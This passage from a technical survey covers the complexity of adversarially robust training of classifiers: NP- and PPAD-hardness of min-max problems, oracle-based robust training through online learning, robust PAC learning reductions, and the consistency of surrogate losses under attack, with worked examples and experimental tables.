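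The first sum is essential. If every input is ½, each sⱼ is 1.5 and no clause incurs a penalty, even if the formula has no solution. The original proof included an extra gadget meant to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that the gadget excludes nothing between 0 and 1, so the published construction would have accepted every formula.

The result holds even for very restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-hardness for narrow networks by encoding a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of a single input number. But the problem is easy when there are few ReLU units. Fixing which units are active makes the network linear, so a problem with k units can be solved with at most 2ᵏ linear programs. That is about a million programs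 for 20 units, but far too many to solve for 1,000.

The smooth activation functions that Sinha and colleagues recommend make the penalised search easy if the penalty is large enough, but the constrained search can still be hard, as the quadratic over a box shows.

### PPAD: solutions that exist but are hard to find

A second group of theorems concerns game stationarity, which holds at a pair (θ, z) if neither player can gain much by a small move. A smooth objective over a box always has such a pair, so the problem is to find one. Complexity theorists use the class PPAD for search problems of this kind.

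The End-of-the-Line problem is set in a network of one-way roads between 2ᴺ towns, where each town has at most one road in and one road out. A short program returns the neighbours of any town. We know one town where a route starts, and we want another town where a route starts or ends. One must exist, because the route from the known town has to end somewhere. Following that route always finds one, but for N = 100 it may take 10³⁰ steps. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, but the evidence that none exists is weaker than for NP-hard problems.

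The usual algorithm for game stationarity is gradient descent-ascent, which moves θ down the gradient and z up it. Ordinary gradient descent cannot cycle, because every sufficiently short step lowers the objective. Descent-ascent has no quantity that is guaranteed to fall in this way. On the objective θz, each simultaneous step of size η multiplies the distance from the stationary point (0, 0) by √(1 + η²), so the iterates move away from it. Other methods solve this example easily, but the theorems show that none works efficiently for all smooth objectives.

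Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved the first of these theorems. The problem is to find a pair at which no move shorter than about √(2τ/L) gains either player more than τ, and it is PPAD-complete when the constraints may link the two players' choices. They also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query the objective and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/τ, the dimension and the two constants that limit the objective's slope and curvature. For the corresponding minimisation problem, on the order of L/τ queries are enough if the objective stays between −1 and 1.

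This proof depends on the linked constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler version with the objective ⟨F(θ), θ − z⟩, where F is a linear map plus a constant and the associated equilibrium problem is PPAD-hard. The constraints keep z close to θ. The gradient in z is −F(θ), and the gradient in θ is F(θ) plus a small term proportional to θ − z. Both players therefore move roughly along F, and a stationary pair solves the equilibrium problem. But this objective is linear in z, so the inner problem is concave, and concave inner problems with separate constraints can be solved in polynomial time. The 2020 theorem does not apply to adversarial training, because the allowed ball does not depend on the parameters.

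### Separate constraints

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed this limitation in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proving that finding a game-stationary pair is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from a box.

The proof encodes a logic circuit with loops. Finding consistent values for the nodes of such a circuit is PPAD-hard. Both players have variables for every node, and a node has the value 1 if the two players' variables for it are far apart and 0 if they are close. For each node q, the objective contains a product s_q·H_q. The factor s_q computes the value q should have from the nodes that feed into it, and H_q is meant to push the players' variables for q apart when s_q is 1.

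The variables at q also affect the gates that q feeds into, which adds an unwanted force Δ_q. To counter this, the proof makes n copies of the variables and adds a term Mᵢ‖θᵢ − zᵢ‖² to copy i, where the numbers Mᵢ are evenly spaced over a range that grows in proportion to n. If Mᵢ + Δ_q is far from zero, one player gains by approaching the other and gets within a distance of order 1/|Mᵢ + Δ_q| of it inside the box. These distances add up to about log n over all the copies, which limits Δ_q to about log n. The Mᵢ span a much wider range, so Mᵢ nearly cancels Δ_q in some copies.

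The other obstacle is that no suitable H_q can always drive the players apart, because Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a stationary point at which they coincide. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore build H_q from the same kind of linear problem as in the 2024 proof, so that any such point solves that problem. A stationary pair then gives a solution either to the circuit or to the linear problem. Either solution is enough, because both problems encode the same End-of-the-Line instance.

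Several stronger results followed within months. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved an exponential lower bound on queries for separate constraints, again without a conjecture. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that quadratic objectives are already PPAD-hard, even if each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached the quadratic result independently. Its hardness proof needs a tolerance that shrinks as the dimension grows, and the paper leaves open whether the problem is easier with a fixed tolerance.

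*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) considers players with one variable each. Deterministic methods then need on the order of 1/√τ queries, where τ is the tolerance. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 queries for a tolerance of one millionth. The exponential difficulty therefore requires many variables.

### An equilibrium is not a minimum of the worst-case loss

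Adversarial training has separate constraints but a different goal. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that it is a sequential game, in which the trainer chooses the parameters first and the adversary responds. The trainer has a best choice if the loss is continuous and both constraint sets are closed and bounded, but an equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing their choice alone, may not exist.

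The loss (θ − z)², with both variables between 0 and 1, shows the difference. At θ = z = 0, both gradients are zero, so the pair is game-stationary. But the adversary could move to z = 1, so the worst-case loss at θ = 0 is 1, the highest possible. The best parameter is θ = ½, with a worst-case loss of ¼. Its worst inputs are z = 0 and z = 1, but neither pair is stationary, because the gradient in θ is 1 or −1. An equilibrium solver could therefore return θ = 0, and it would reject θ = ½ paired with either of its worst inputs.

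A stationary point of the game can also be trivial to find when robust training is NP-hard. One example is the loss θ(h(δ) − k + ½), where θ is between 0 and 1, h is the max-cut function and k is a positive whole number. If the largest cut has size h*, the worst-case loss is θ(h* − k + ½). This is smallest at θ = 0 if a cut of size at least k exists and at θ = 1 if not, so finding the best value of this single parameter solves max-cut. Yet θ = 1 and δ = 0 is always a stationary pair, because h and its gradient are zero at δ = 0.

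All the difficulty in this example is in the inner search, since anyone who knew h* could choose θ at once. More generally, Jin and colleagues note that the outer problem has efficient guarantees if a subroutine can approximately maximise the loss. In the earlier analysis with a separate adversary for each example, training takes about 1/τ⁴ steps if the loss is smooth in the parameters and every search is accurate enough.

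The PPAD theorems therefore rule out efficient algorithms that find a game-stationary pair for every smooth objective, unless PPAD-complete problems are easy. They do not rule out efficient robust training when a good inner search is available. The NP-hardness results are the more relevant obstacle. The one-parameter example also limits surrogates. If every smooth loss had a smooth surrogate with quickly computable gradients, moderate constants and near-stationary points only where the worst-case loss has them, gradient descent on the surrogate would solve max-cut in polynomial time. The penalised surrogate avoids this conclusion because its guarantee requires a penalty that weakens the adversary.

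### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that their theorem gives a fundamental reason why adversarial systems are hard to train. This is plausible for generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other and often cycle. It is less convincing for adversarial training, because the adversary starts a new search at every step and Mądry and colleagues saw the training loss fall steadily.

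The NP-hardness results also describe the worst case. The lemma of Sinha and colleagues shows only that some parameters make the search NP-hard. In the proofs, those parameters encode a logic formula, and nothing suggests that training on images by gradient descent would produce them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) built 96 networks from formulas to get test cases of this kind. Trained networks may also have far fewer relevant ReLU units than their size suggests, since only units that can switch on or off within the ball add to the number of linear programs.

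Sälzer and Lange observe that practical networks easily meet the structural requirements of their hardness proof. An ordinary architecture therefore doesn't rule out hardness, and any reason to expect an easier search has to come from the particular weights. The clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found are some evidence that the search is easier on trained networks, but a hard network could produce the same pattern. Suppose a network encodes a formula that has 50 variables and exactly one solution. The network's maximum output is 25, and assignments that violate one clause give 24. Thousands of searches could end near 24 without finding the solution.

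Missing that maximum would reduce the output by only 4%, which may be acceptable in practice. Max-cut is also easier to solve approximately, and a well-known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees about 88% of the largest cut. But the convergence guarantee for training requires the search error to shrink with τ², and a fixed percentage doesn't ensure that. In the one-parameter example, a search that finds a cut of size k − 1 when the largest has size k gives a slope of −½ instead of ½, so training moves θ to the wrong end of its range.

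## Robust training by repeated calls to an ordinary solver

A second kind of reduction treats a complete training routine as an oracle, calls it many times on reweighted or perturbed data, and combines the outputs. It does not need a smooth surrogate. If the adversary chooses from a finite list of perturbations, the loss does not have to be smooth in the parameters or concave in the input.

The calls form a repeated game. In each round the adversary chooses a perturbation, or a set of weights over perturbations, and the learner plays whatever the training routine returns in response. The adversary's regret is the average loss that the best fixed perturbation would have caused over all rounds, minus the average loss the adversary caused. Several simple rules for choosing perturbations or weights make this regret approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the learner does.

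The training routine keeps the loss low on each choice the adversary makes. Because the adversary's regret vanishes, no fixed perturbation would have caused a much higher average loss than those choices did. So the T solutions that the routine returned have low average loss under any fixed perturbation.

### When the solutions can be averaged

*Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) applied this argument to problems with uncertain constraints. The task is to find an x such that fᵢ(x, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every constraint i and every allowed value of the noise uᵢ. In robust training, f could be the loss minus a target, and bisection on the target would find the lowest achievable worst-case loss.

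The analysis assumes that each fᵢ is convex in x and concave in uᵢ, and the allowed noise forms a convex set of diameter D. The gradient of fᵢ with respect to the noise has length at most G. The oracle solves the ordinary problem for fixed noise. It either returns an x that violates no constraint by more than τ or correctly reports that no solution exists.

In each round the adversary moves every uᵢ one gradient ascent step and projects it back into the allowed set. The learner then calls the oracle with the new noise. If the oracle ever reports failure, the robust problem has no solution, since that noise was allowed. Otherwise, after G²D²/τ² rounds, the algorithm returns the average of all the x's.

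The proof starts from the oracle's guarantee that each constraint is at most τ in every round. The average regret of gradient ascent is at most GD/√T, which equals τ when T = G²D²/τ². The average of fᵢ over the rounds is therefore at most 2τ for any fixed noise, and by convexity the averaged x violates each constraint by at most 2τ.

For linear constraints with Euclidean noise of size 0.1 and τ = 0.01, this takes 400 calls. Halving τ quadruples the number of calls. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect the number of calls through G.

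Ben-Tal and colleagues suggest that the method can approximate NP-hard robust problems, and give semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices, as an example. But the version they treat can be solved in polynomial time, because the noise enters each constraint linearly and the worst case therefore has a formula. The practical benefit of the reduction is that it can reuse a fast specialised solver, such as one for network flows, when the robust problem lacks the structure that makes the solver fast.

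### When they cannot

Averaging the weights of several neural networks generally doesn't produce a good network. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, therefore keep all T solutions. They consider m loss functions L₁, …, L_m with values between 0 and 1, for instance one for each type of image corruption. Their oracle accepts any weights over these losses and returns a solution whose weighted average loss is at most α times the lowest possible. The adversary sets the weight of type i in proportion to

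exp(η × total loss so far under type i).

These are the weights that appear in the gradient of the soft maximum, applied here to losses summed over the rounds. Let R* be the lowest worst-case loss that any single solution achieves. With a suitable η, a solution drawn at random from the T that the oracle returned has an expected loss, under every type, of at most

αR* + √(2 log(m)/T).

An approximate solver for averages thus gives an equally approximate solution for the worst case, plus an error that vanishes.

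Suppose a training routine can return three networks, with the following losses.

| Network | Rotation | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With equal weights the routine returns A, which does badly on noise. With η = 1, the next rounds go as follows.

| Round | Weight on rotation | Weight on blur | Weight on noise | Network returned |
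|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.51 | B |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | B |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 | A |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.52 | B |

A random draw from these five networks has an expected loss of 0.36 on rotation, 0.22 on blur and 0.38 on noise. The adversary's weighted loss averaged 0.29, while putting all the weight on noise would have given 0.38, so the regret is 0.09. The best mixture of A and B has a worst-case loss of 0.37.

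C is the best single network, with a worst-case loss of 0.5, but the routine never returns it because, whatever the weights, either A or B has an average loss of at most 0.37. Even an exact oracle for averages can therefore miss the best single solution.

The gradual reweighting also matters. If the adversary always put all its weight on the type that the latest network handles worst, the routine would alternate between A and B, and the mixture's loss on noise would stay at 0.45.

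Chen and colleagues prove that finding a good single solution is NP-hard in general, even with an exact oracle for averages. In their construction, a random choice among m easy solutions has an expected loss of only 1/m under each of the m loss functions, but each solution has a loss of 1 under one of the functions. The low expected loss is useful only if the adversary must choose a loss function before the random draw.

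If the loss is convex in the prediction, one can average the T networks' predictions instead. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in this sense. This ensemble is deterministic and satisfies the same bound, but each input must be run through all T networks.

### Experiments with corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with four sets of four corruptions each, such as adding a chequered background or shrinking the image by 25%. They trained 50 small networks in succession, each for 500 batches. The hybrid version gives each image one corruption, drawn according to the current weights. The composite version trains on all four corrupted copies of each image and weights their losses. The table shows the loss on the worst corruption, averaged over the 50 networks except in the last row.

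| Training | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Equal weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Reweighted, hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Reweighted, composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite, averaged predictions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The fairest comparison is between equal weights and the hybrid version, which differ only in the reweighting. Reweighting helped a lot on backgrounds and hardly at all on pixel noise. The composite version processes four times as many images per batch, which may explain some of its advantage. Averaging predictions also tends to help ordinary networks, so the last row doesn't measure the effect of reweighting alone. The theorem doesn't strictly apply because the losses exceed 1. The corruptions are also fixed transformations, which are much milder than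 changes found by searching for the worst pixels.

In a second experiment, the task was to choose a few people in a network so that an opinion starting with them would spread as widely as possible. The true connections could be any of several random graphs. On one set of graphs, the method reached at least 94 people on average, compared with 83 for the best alternative. The best single choice it found did almost as well as its random mixture of choices on that set, but only about half as well on another.

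### A training run as the unit of cost

For three perturbation types and an exact oracle, the bound above requires about 22,000 calls to guarantee an error of 0.01, and each call is a training run. If some solution has a worst-case loss of zero, a second bound in the paper, 2 log(m)/T, reduces this to 220. Ten-step PGD training takes eleven times as many passes as ordinary training, which is equivalent to only eleven calls.

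| | Penalised surrogate | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of cost | One gradient | One training run |
| Number of units | About 1/τ⁴, times the inner search | 2 log(m)/τ² |
| Meaning of τ | Size of the gradient | Excess worst-case loss |
| Main assumption | Smooth loss and a large penalty | Near-optimal training on any weighted average |
| Result | One model | A mixture or ensemble |

The assumption about training is strong, because gradient descent on a network guarantees only an approximate stationary point. If the best achievable loss is 0.01 and training reaches 0.05, α is 5, and the bound on the worst-case loss is five times as high. Researchers usually can't compute α, even when they can check that a network trains well.

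One can also change the weights after every gradient step, which takes less computation but loses this guarantee. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with 21 types of attack. Generating all 21 at every step would require computation proportional to their number, so the method picks one per step using a bandit algorithm, which balances choices that have worked well against choices it has rarely tried.

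The attacks interfere with each other. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-10 network on individual attacks for three epochs each, the total loss in accuracy across attack types outweighed the total gain. But Wang's method rewards attacks on which the loss is falling quickly, whereas Chen and colleagues increase the weights of attacks on which the loss is high. Wang's method therefore aims at good overall robustness and has no guarantee for the worst attack type.

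### A separate choice for every example

The adversary in these games chooses one type of perturbation for the whole dataset, whereas in adversarial training it chooses separately for each example. With k perturbations and n examples, it then has kⁿ combinations. The logarithm of that number is n log k, which would make the bound on the number of calls proportional to n.

Keeping separate weights for each example avoids this. The total loss is an average over examples, so the regret is the average of n separate regrets, each of order √(log(k)/T). The number of calls then depends on k but not on n. Feige, Mansour and Schapire proposed this algorithm in 2015, and *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) extended it from binary classification to multiclass classification and regression.

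*Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) shows why reweighting is necessary. Its oracle performs empirical risk minimisation (ERM), returning the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. A single call on a dataset containing every perturbation can return the less robust of two classifiers. In the paper's example, there are 2n training points with n perturbations each. One classifier gets a single perturbation wrong for each of n − 1 points, and another gets all n perturbations of one point wrong. ERM returns the first because it makes n − 1 errors instead of n. With n = 100, an adversary can fool that classifier on 49.5% of the points but the other on only 0.5%.

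Reweighting corrects this quickly. After the first round, the algorithm raises the weight of each misclassified perturbation by, say, 10%, then rescales each point's weights to sum to 1. The total weight on the first classifier's errors rises from 0.99 to about 1.09, while the total on the second's errors stays at 1. The next call therefore returns the second classifier, as do all later calls.

The final classifier takes a majority vote of the classifiers returned by 32 ln(k)/e² solver calls, where k is the number of perturbations and e is the allowed error. Its error rate under attack is at most twice the lowest achievable rate, plus e. The factor of two arises because the vote fails only when at least half of the classifiers fail, so its error is at most twice their average error. For 1,000 perturbations and e = 0.1, this takes about 22,000 calls.

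### When the perturbations form a continuum

The number of calls grows only with log k, but the adversary has to store a weight for each of the k perturbations. If it can raise or lower the value of each of 784 pixels by a fixed amount, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ perturbations. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 543, but no computer can store 2⁷⁸⁴ weights.

Ben-Tal and colleagues avoid the list by taking gradient steps, and Chen and colleagues extend their own method to infinitely many losses. Both approaches require the loss to be concave in the perturbation, which is rarely true of neural network losses.

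A second algorithm by Ben-Tal and colleagues allows a non-convex set of noise values if the constraints are linear in the noise and another oracle can find the worst noise. In each round, the adversary finds the worst noise against the sum of all earlier solutions, plus a random term that keeps its choice from changing too abruptly. The algorithm also handles quadratic constraints with Euclidean noise, because they become linear when products of noise variables are treated as new variables. The oracle then has to solve a quadratic problem over a ball, which is easy. For neural networks, the adversary would have to find the worst input against all the earlier networks at once, and this can be NP-hard for even one network.

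An exact search may not be enough either. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which both players have infinitely many choices and can only ask for a best response. Each player keeps a finite list of choices and extends it with best responses. The number of rounds can be exponential in the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best online learner may have to make before it identifies the right rule. This dimension is infinite even for thresholds on a line.

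Assos and colleagues expect some exponential dependence of this kind because of a lower bound by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren. For some lists of N choices, a player who learns only from best responses and individual losses needs on the order of √N queries to achieve vanishing regret. A player who keeps an explicit weight for each choice needs only about log N rounds, but updating the weights takes N operations per round.

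### From ordinary to robust learnability

Learning theory has a related result about new data. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows that any algorithm that learns ordinary classifiers can also be used to learn robust ones, provided a perfectly robust classifier exists. The oracle is a PAC learner, which returns an accurate classifier with high probability if it receives enough random examples.

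The reduction uses boosting, which combines many mediocre classifiers into a good one. It lists every perturbation of every training example, draws a small sample from the list, and calls the learner on that sample. It then lowers the weight of the perturbations that the returned classifier gets right, and repeats the process. After 112 ln(N) successful calls for a list of N perturbed examples, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right on any given entry, so a majority vote makes no errors on the list. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 perturbations each, this takes about 1,550 calls, each on a small sample.

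That only ensures robustness on the training data. To extend robustness to new data, a second layer of boosting uses the whole procedure as its learner, which raises the number of calls to the order of (log n + log k)². The amount of data needed does not depend on k. Montasser and colleagues also prove that some problems need on the order of log k calls, even if the learner returns only very simple classifiers.

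The algorithm still has to list the perturbations or sample from them with the right weights. If it can only run an attack that returns one successful perturbation, as in adversarial training, it may need k attacks. Using an online learner that makes at most M mistakes removes the dependence on k. The number of examples, learner calls and attacks is then at most (2M/e)·log(M/p), where e is the allowed error rate and p is the allowed probability of failure.

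These counts exclude the computation needed to handle the perturbations, which can be prohibitive. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2019 that, under plausible complexity assumptions, some problems are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but computationally intractable to learn robustly.

The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It also depends on the dual dimension d*, which is the same quantity with the roles of points and classifiers reversed. The two are equal for linear classifiers, but for other classes d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. The 2020 reduction needs about d·d*²/e examples, ignoring logarithms.

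In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reduces this to about d/e. For linear classifiers on 784-pixel images, where d = d* = 785, this takes about 600,000 times less data, ignoring constants. The method trains robust classifiers on about d* random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may be vulnerable to some perturbation of most new examples, but few perturbations fool many classifiers at once. The vote is essential because, for some classes with d = 1, no method that returns a single member of the class can learn robustly.

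However, this result needs a much stronger oracle. Each call must exactly minimise the robust error on the training data, which is the problem adversarial training is meant to solve. The first layer of the 2020 reduction can build such an oracle from an ordinary learner, but this takes more calls and a richer class of classifiers. Montasser also proves that some classes need on the order of d* calls no matter how much data is available, whereas in ordinary learning a majority vote over three calls is enough to achieve the best possible rate.

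## Whether a low surrogate loss means few errors under attack

People who deploy a classifier care about its robust error, the share of inputs an attacker can get misclassified by moving each one at most ε. Robust error changes in jumps as the parameters change, so gradient methods can't minimise it directly. Training instead minimises the worst-case value of a loss such as cross-entropy. This worst-case loss is a surrogate for robust error even when the inner maximisation is exact.

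A very low worst-case loss guarantees few errors under attack. With labels y = ±1 and a score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)) of the margin m = y·f(x) is at least log 2, about 0.69, whenever the prediction is wrong. The robust error is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by log 2. If that average is 0.05, the robust error is at most about 7.2%, but once it reaches log 2 the bound no longer excludes any error rate. The same bound holds for cross-entropy with more classes, because a model that misclassifies an input gives the correct class a probability of at most one half.

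If no classifier can protect every input, the loss can't approach zero. The important question is then whether minimising the loss also minimises the robust error.

### Consistency and a two-point counterexample

A loss is consistent for a data distribution if, whenever the average loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, their error rate does too. Both lowest values are taken over all scoring functions, not only those that a particular network can represent. Theorists simply call a loss consistent if this holds for every distribution.

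Without an adversary, the best score at one input doesn't depend on the scores elsewhere. If 70% of the examples at some input have label 1, the logistic loss is lowest at a score of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which has the right sign. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent exactly when its derivative at margin zero exists and is negative, as the logistic loss's is. If the labels at an input are evenly split, the best score is zero, and the sign doesn't matter because either prediction is wrong half the time.

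*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) gives an example in which an adversary makes the sign of the score matter. The two inputs are −1 and 1, each with evenly split labels, and the adversary can move either input to the other. Always predicting the same class gives a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. If the score is instead s at the input 1 and −s at the input −1, with s > 0, the adversary can always move the input to the point where the score has the wrong sign for its label, so the robust error is 100%. The worst-case logistic loss is then log(1 + exp(s)).

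| Score s | Worst-case logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6931 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.6936 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.6982 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.7444 | 100% |

As s shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum but the robust error stays at 100%.

### Which losses are consistent under attack

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proved that no convex loss is consistent under attack for every distribution. Earlier papers reached similar conclusions about calibration, a weaker property that considers one input at a time. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argued against convex losses for linear models, and *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extended the negative result to other classes of models, including one with ReLU units.

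Meunier and colleagues object that both papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for either label. Under that definition, convex losses fail even without an adversary, because an input with evenly split labels gets a score of zero and an error of 100%. The objection is fair, but the negative result still holds, because Meunier and colleagues' own theorem uses a definition without this flaw and the scores in the two-point example are not zero.

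Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. A loss h that falls continuously to zero as the margin grows is consistent under attack if and only if, for some a,

½h(a) + ½h(−a) < h(0).

A convex loss can't satisfy this condition, because the average of its values at a and −a is never below its value at zero. When the condition holds, scores near zero are never optimal, even for evenly split labels. A model with nearly minimal loss therefore keeps its scores away from zero, where an adversary could change their sign with hardly any effect on the loss.

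The margin loss min(1, max(0, 1 − m)) and the shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(m − 1)) both satisfy the condition. The unshifted sigmoid fails because its average over a and −a is ½ for every a. In the two-point example, the scores 0.01 and −0.01 have a worst-case margin loss of 1, while a constant score of 1 has a loss of 0.5.

Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that, for the margin loss, the robust error is no further above its minimum than the worst-case loss is above its minimum, because the loss is never below the error and the two minima are equal. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a similar bound for every consistent loss, but multiplies the excess loss by 2.62 divided by the gap between the two sides of the condition at the best a. For the shifted sigmoid this factor is 11.3, so a worst-case loss within 0.001 of its minimum puts the robust error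 within 1.1 percentage points of the best possible.

These losses are harder to train with. At a margin of −10, the slope of the shifted sigmoid is about 0.00002, compared with almost 1 for the logistic loss, so badly misclassified examples have very little effect on gradient descent. For a linear model, the robust training problem also loses the convexity that makes it tractable.

### When the logistic loss is good enough

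The two-point example is unusual, and convex losses work for many distributions. Meunier and colleagues show that any loss that is consistent for ordinary classification is also consistent under attack if some classifier has zero robust error, as happens when the classes are more than 2ε apart.

Frank (2024) shows in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for distributions with a density, a standard convex loss is consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them is equally good. If two equally common classes follow one-dimensional Gaussians with the same variance and means 0 and 2, the best robust classifier is unique when ε is below 1. At larger radii, the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable, so always predicting the first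 class and always predicting the second are both optimal, as in the two-point example. If the means are equal but the variances differ, the best robust classifier is unique at every radius. No general method exists yet for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

The bound's usefulness depends on how ambiguous the labels are after the best attack, as well as on uniqueness. If the probability of label 1 at every attacked input is either at most 0.25 or at least 0.75, Frank's 2025 bound for the logistic loss has a factor of 20. The factor rises to 523 if the limits are 0.45 and 0.55.

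Li and Telgarsky offer a simpler remedy, which is to keep the convex loss and adjust the threshold after training. In the two-point example with s = 0.01, predicting class 1 only for scores above 0.02 gives a constant prediction and restores the 50% error. For the logistic loss, they prove that some threshold brings the robust error within

√(1.5e)

of the lowest possible, where e is the amount by which the worst-case loss exceeds its minimum. If e is 0.01, this is 12 percentage points, and if e is 0.0001, it is 1.2 points.

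The proof expresses the worst-case loss as an integral of robust error over all thresholds, with the two classes weighted differently at each threshold. A model with nearly minimal loss can therefore do badly only over a narrow range of thresholds, such as −0.01 to 0.01 in the example. The theorem covers only two classes. Choosing the threshold requires attacking some held-out data, but tuning one number is much easier than training with a non-convex loss.

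### Should the attacker maximise the training loss?

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin, so the perturbation with the highest loss causes an error whenever any perturbation does. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues point out, in the paper on which Cevher's seminar talk was based, that this is not true with three or more classes. Their example uses ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51, which is an error with a cross-entropy of 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the error.

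They therefore give the attacker and the defender different objectives. Let F_j be the model's score for class j before the scores become probabilities. The attacker solves

maximise F_j(x + δ) − F_y(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and all wrong classes j.

The attacker maximises the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The defender then minimises the cross-entropy at the attacker's perturbation. The game is not zero-sum, because the two have different objectives. The attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. With ten classes and ten steps, training takes about 91 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD.

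The exact worst-case cross-entropy, divided by log 2, is an upper bound on the robust error, because it is at least as high as the loss at any perturbation that causes an error. Robey and colleagues' claim that the usual formulation voids all guarantees on robustness is therefore too strong for training, though it is right about testing, where an attack that misses errors makes a model look too robust. The new objective is a tighter bound, 0.71 instead of 2.21 in the example.

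The tighter bound can also be discontinuous. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and one perturbation gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, while another gives them 3/7, 4/7 and almost zero. The attacker does equally well with either, because the most likely wrong class is 4/3 times as likely as the correct one in both cases. But the cross-entropy is 1.20 for the first perturbation and 0.85 for the second, so if a small parameter change makes the attacker switch, the defender's objective jumps by about 0.35. The usual worst-case loss would have only a kink at a tie, so convergence guarantees for smooth worst-case losses are even less applicable to the tighter bound.

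In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and tested each with five attacks. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the five, in per cent.

| Training | No attack, best checkpoint | Attacked, best checkpoint | Attacked, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
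| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA beat PGD by less than a point but needed about eight times as many passes. Its main advantage was that accuracy hardly fell later in training. Robey and colleagues conclude that this late decline, known as robust overfitting, comes from using the wrong surrogate. The surrogate can't be the whole explanation, because the envelope method of Xiao, Zhang and colleagues also removed the decline even though its attacker still maximised the training loss. PGD training with averaged weights has since outperformed all of these methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

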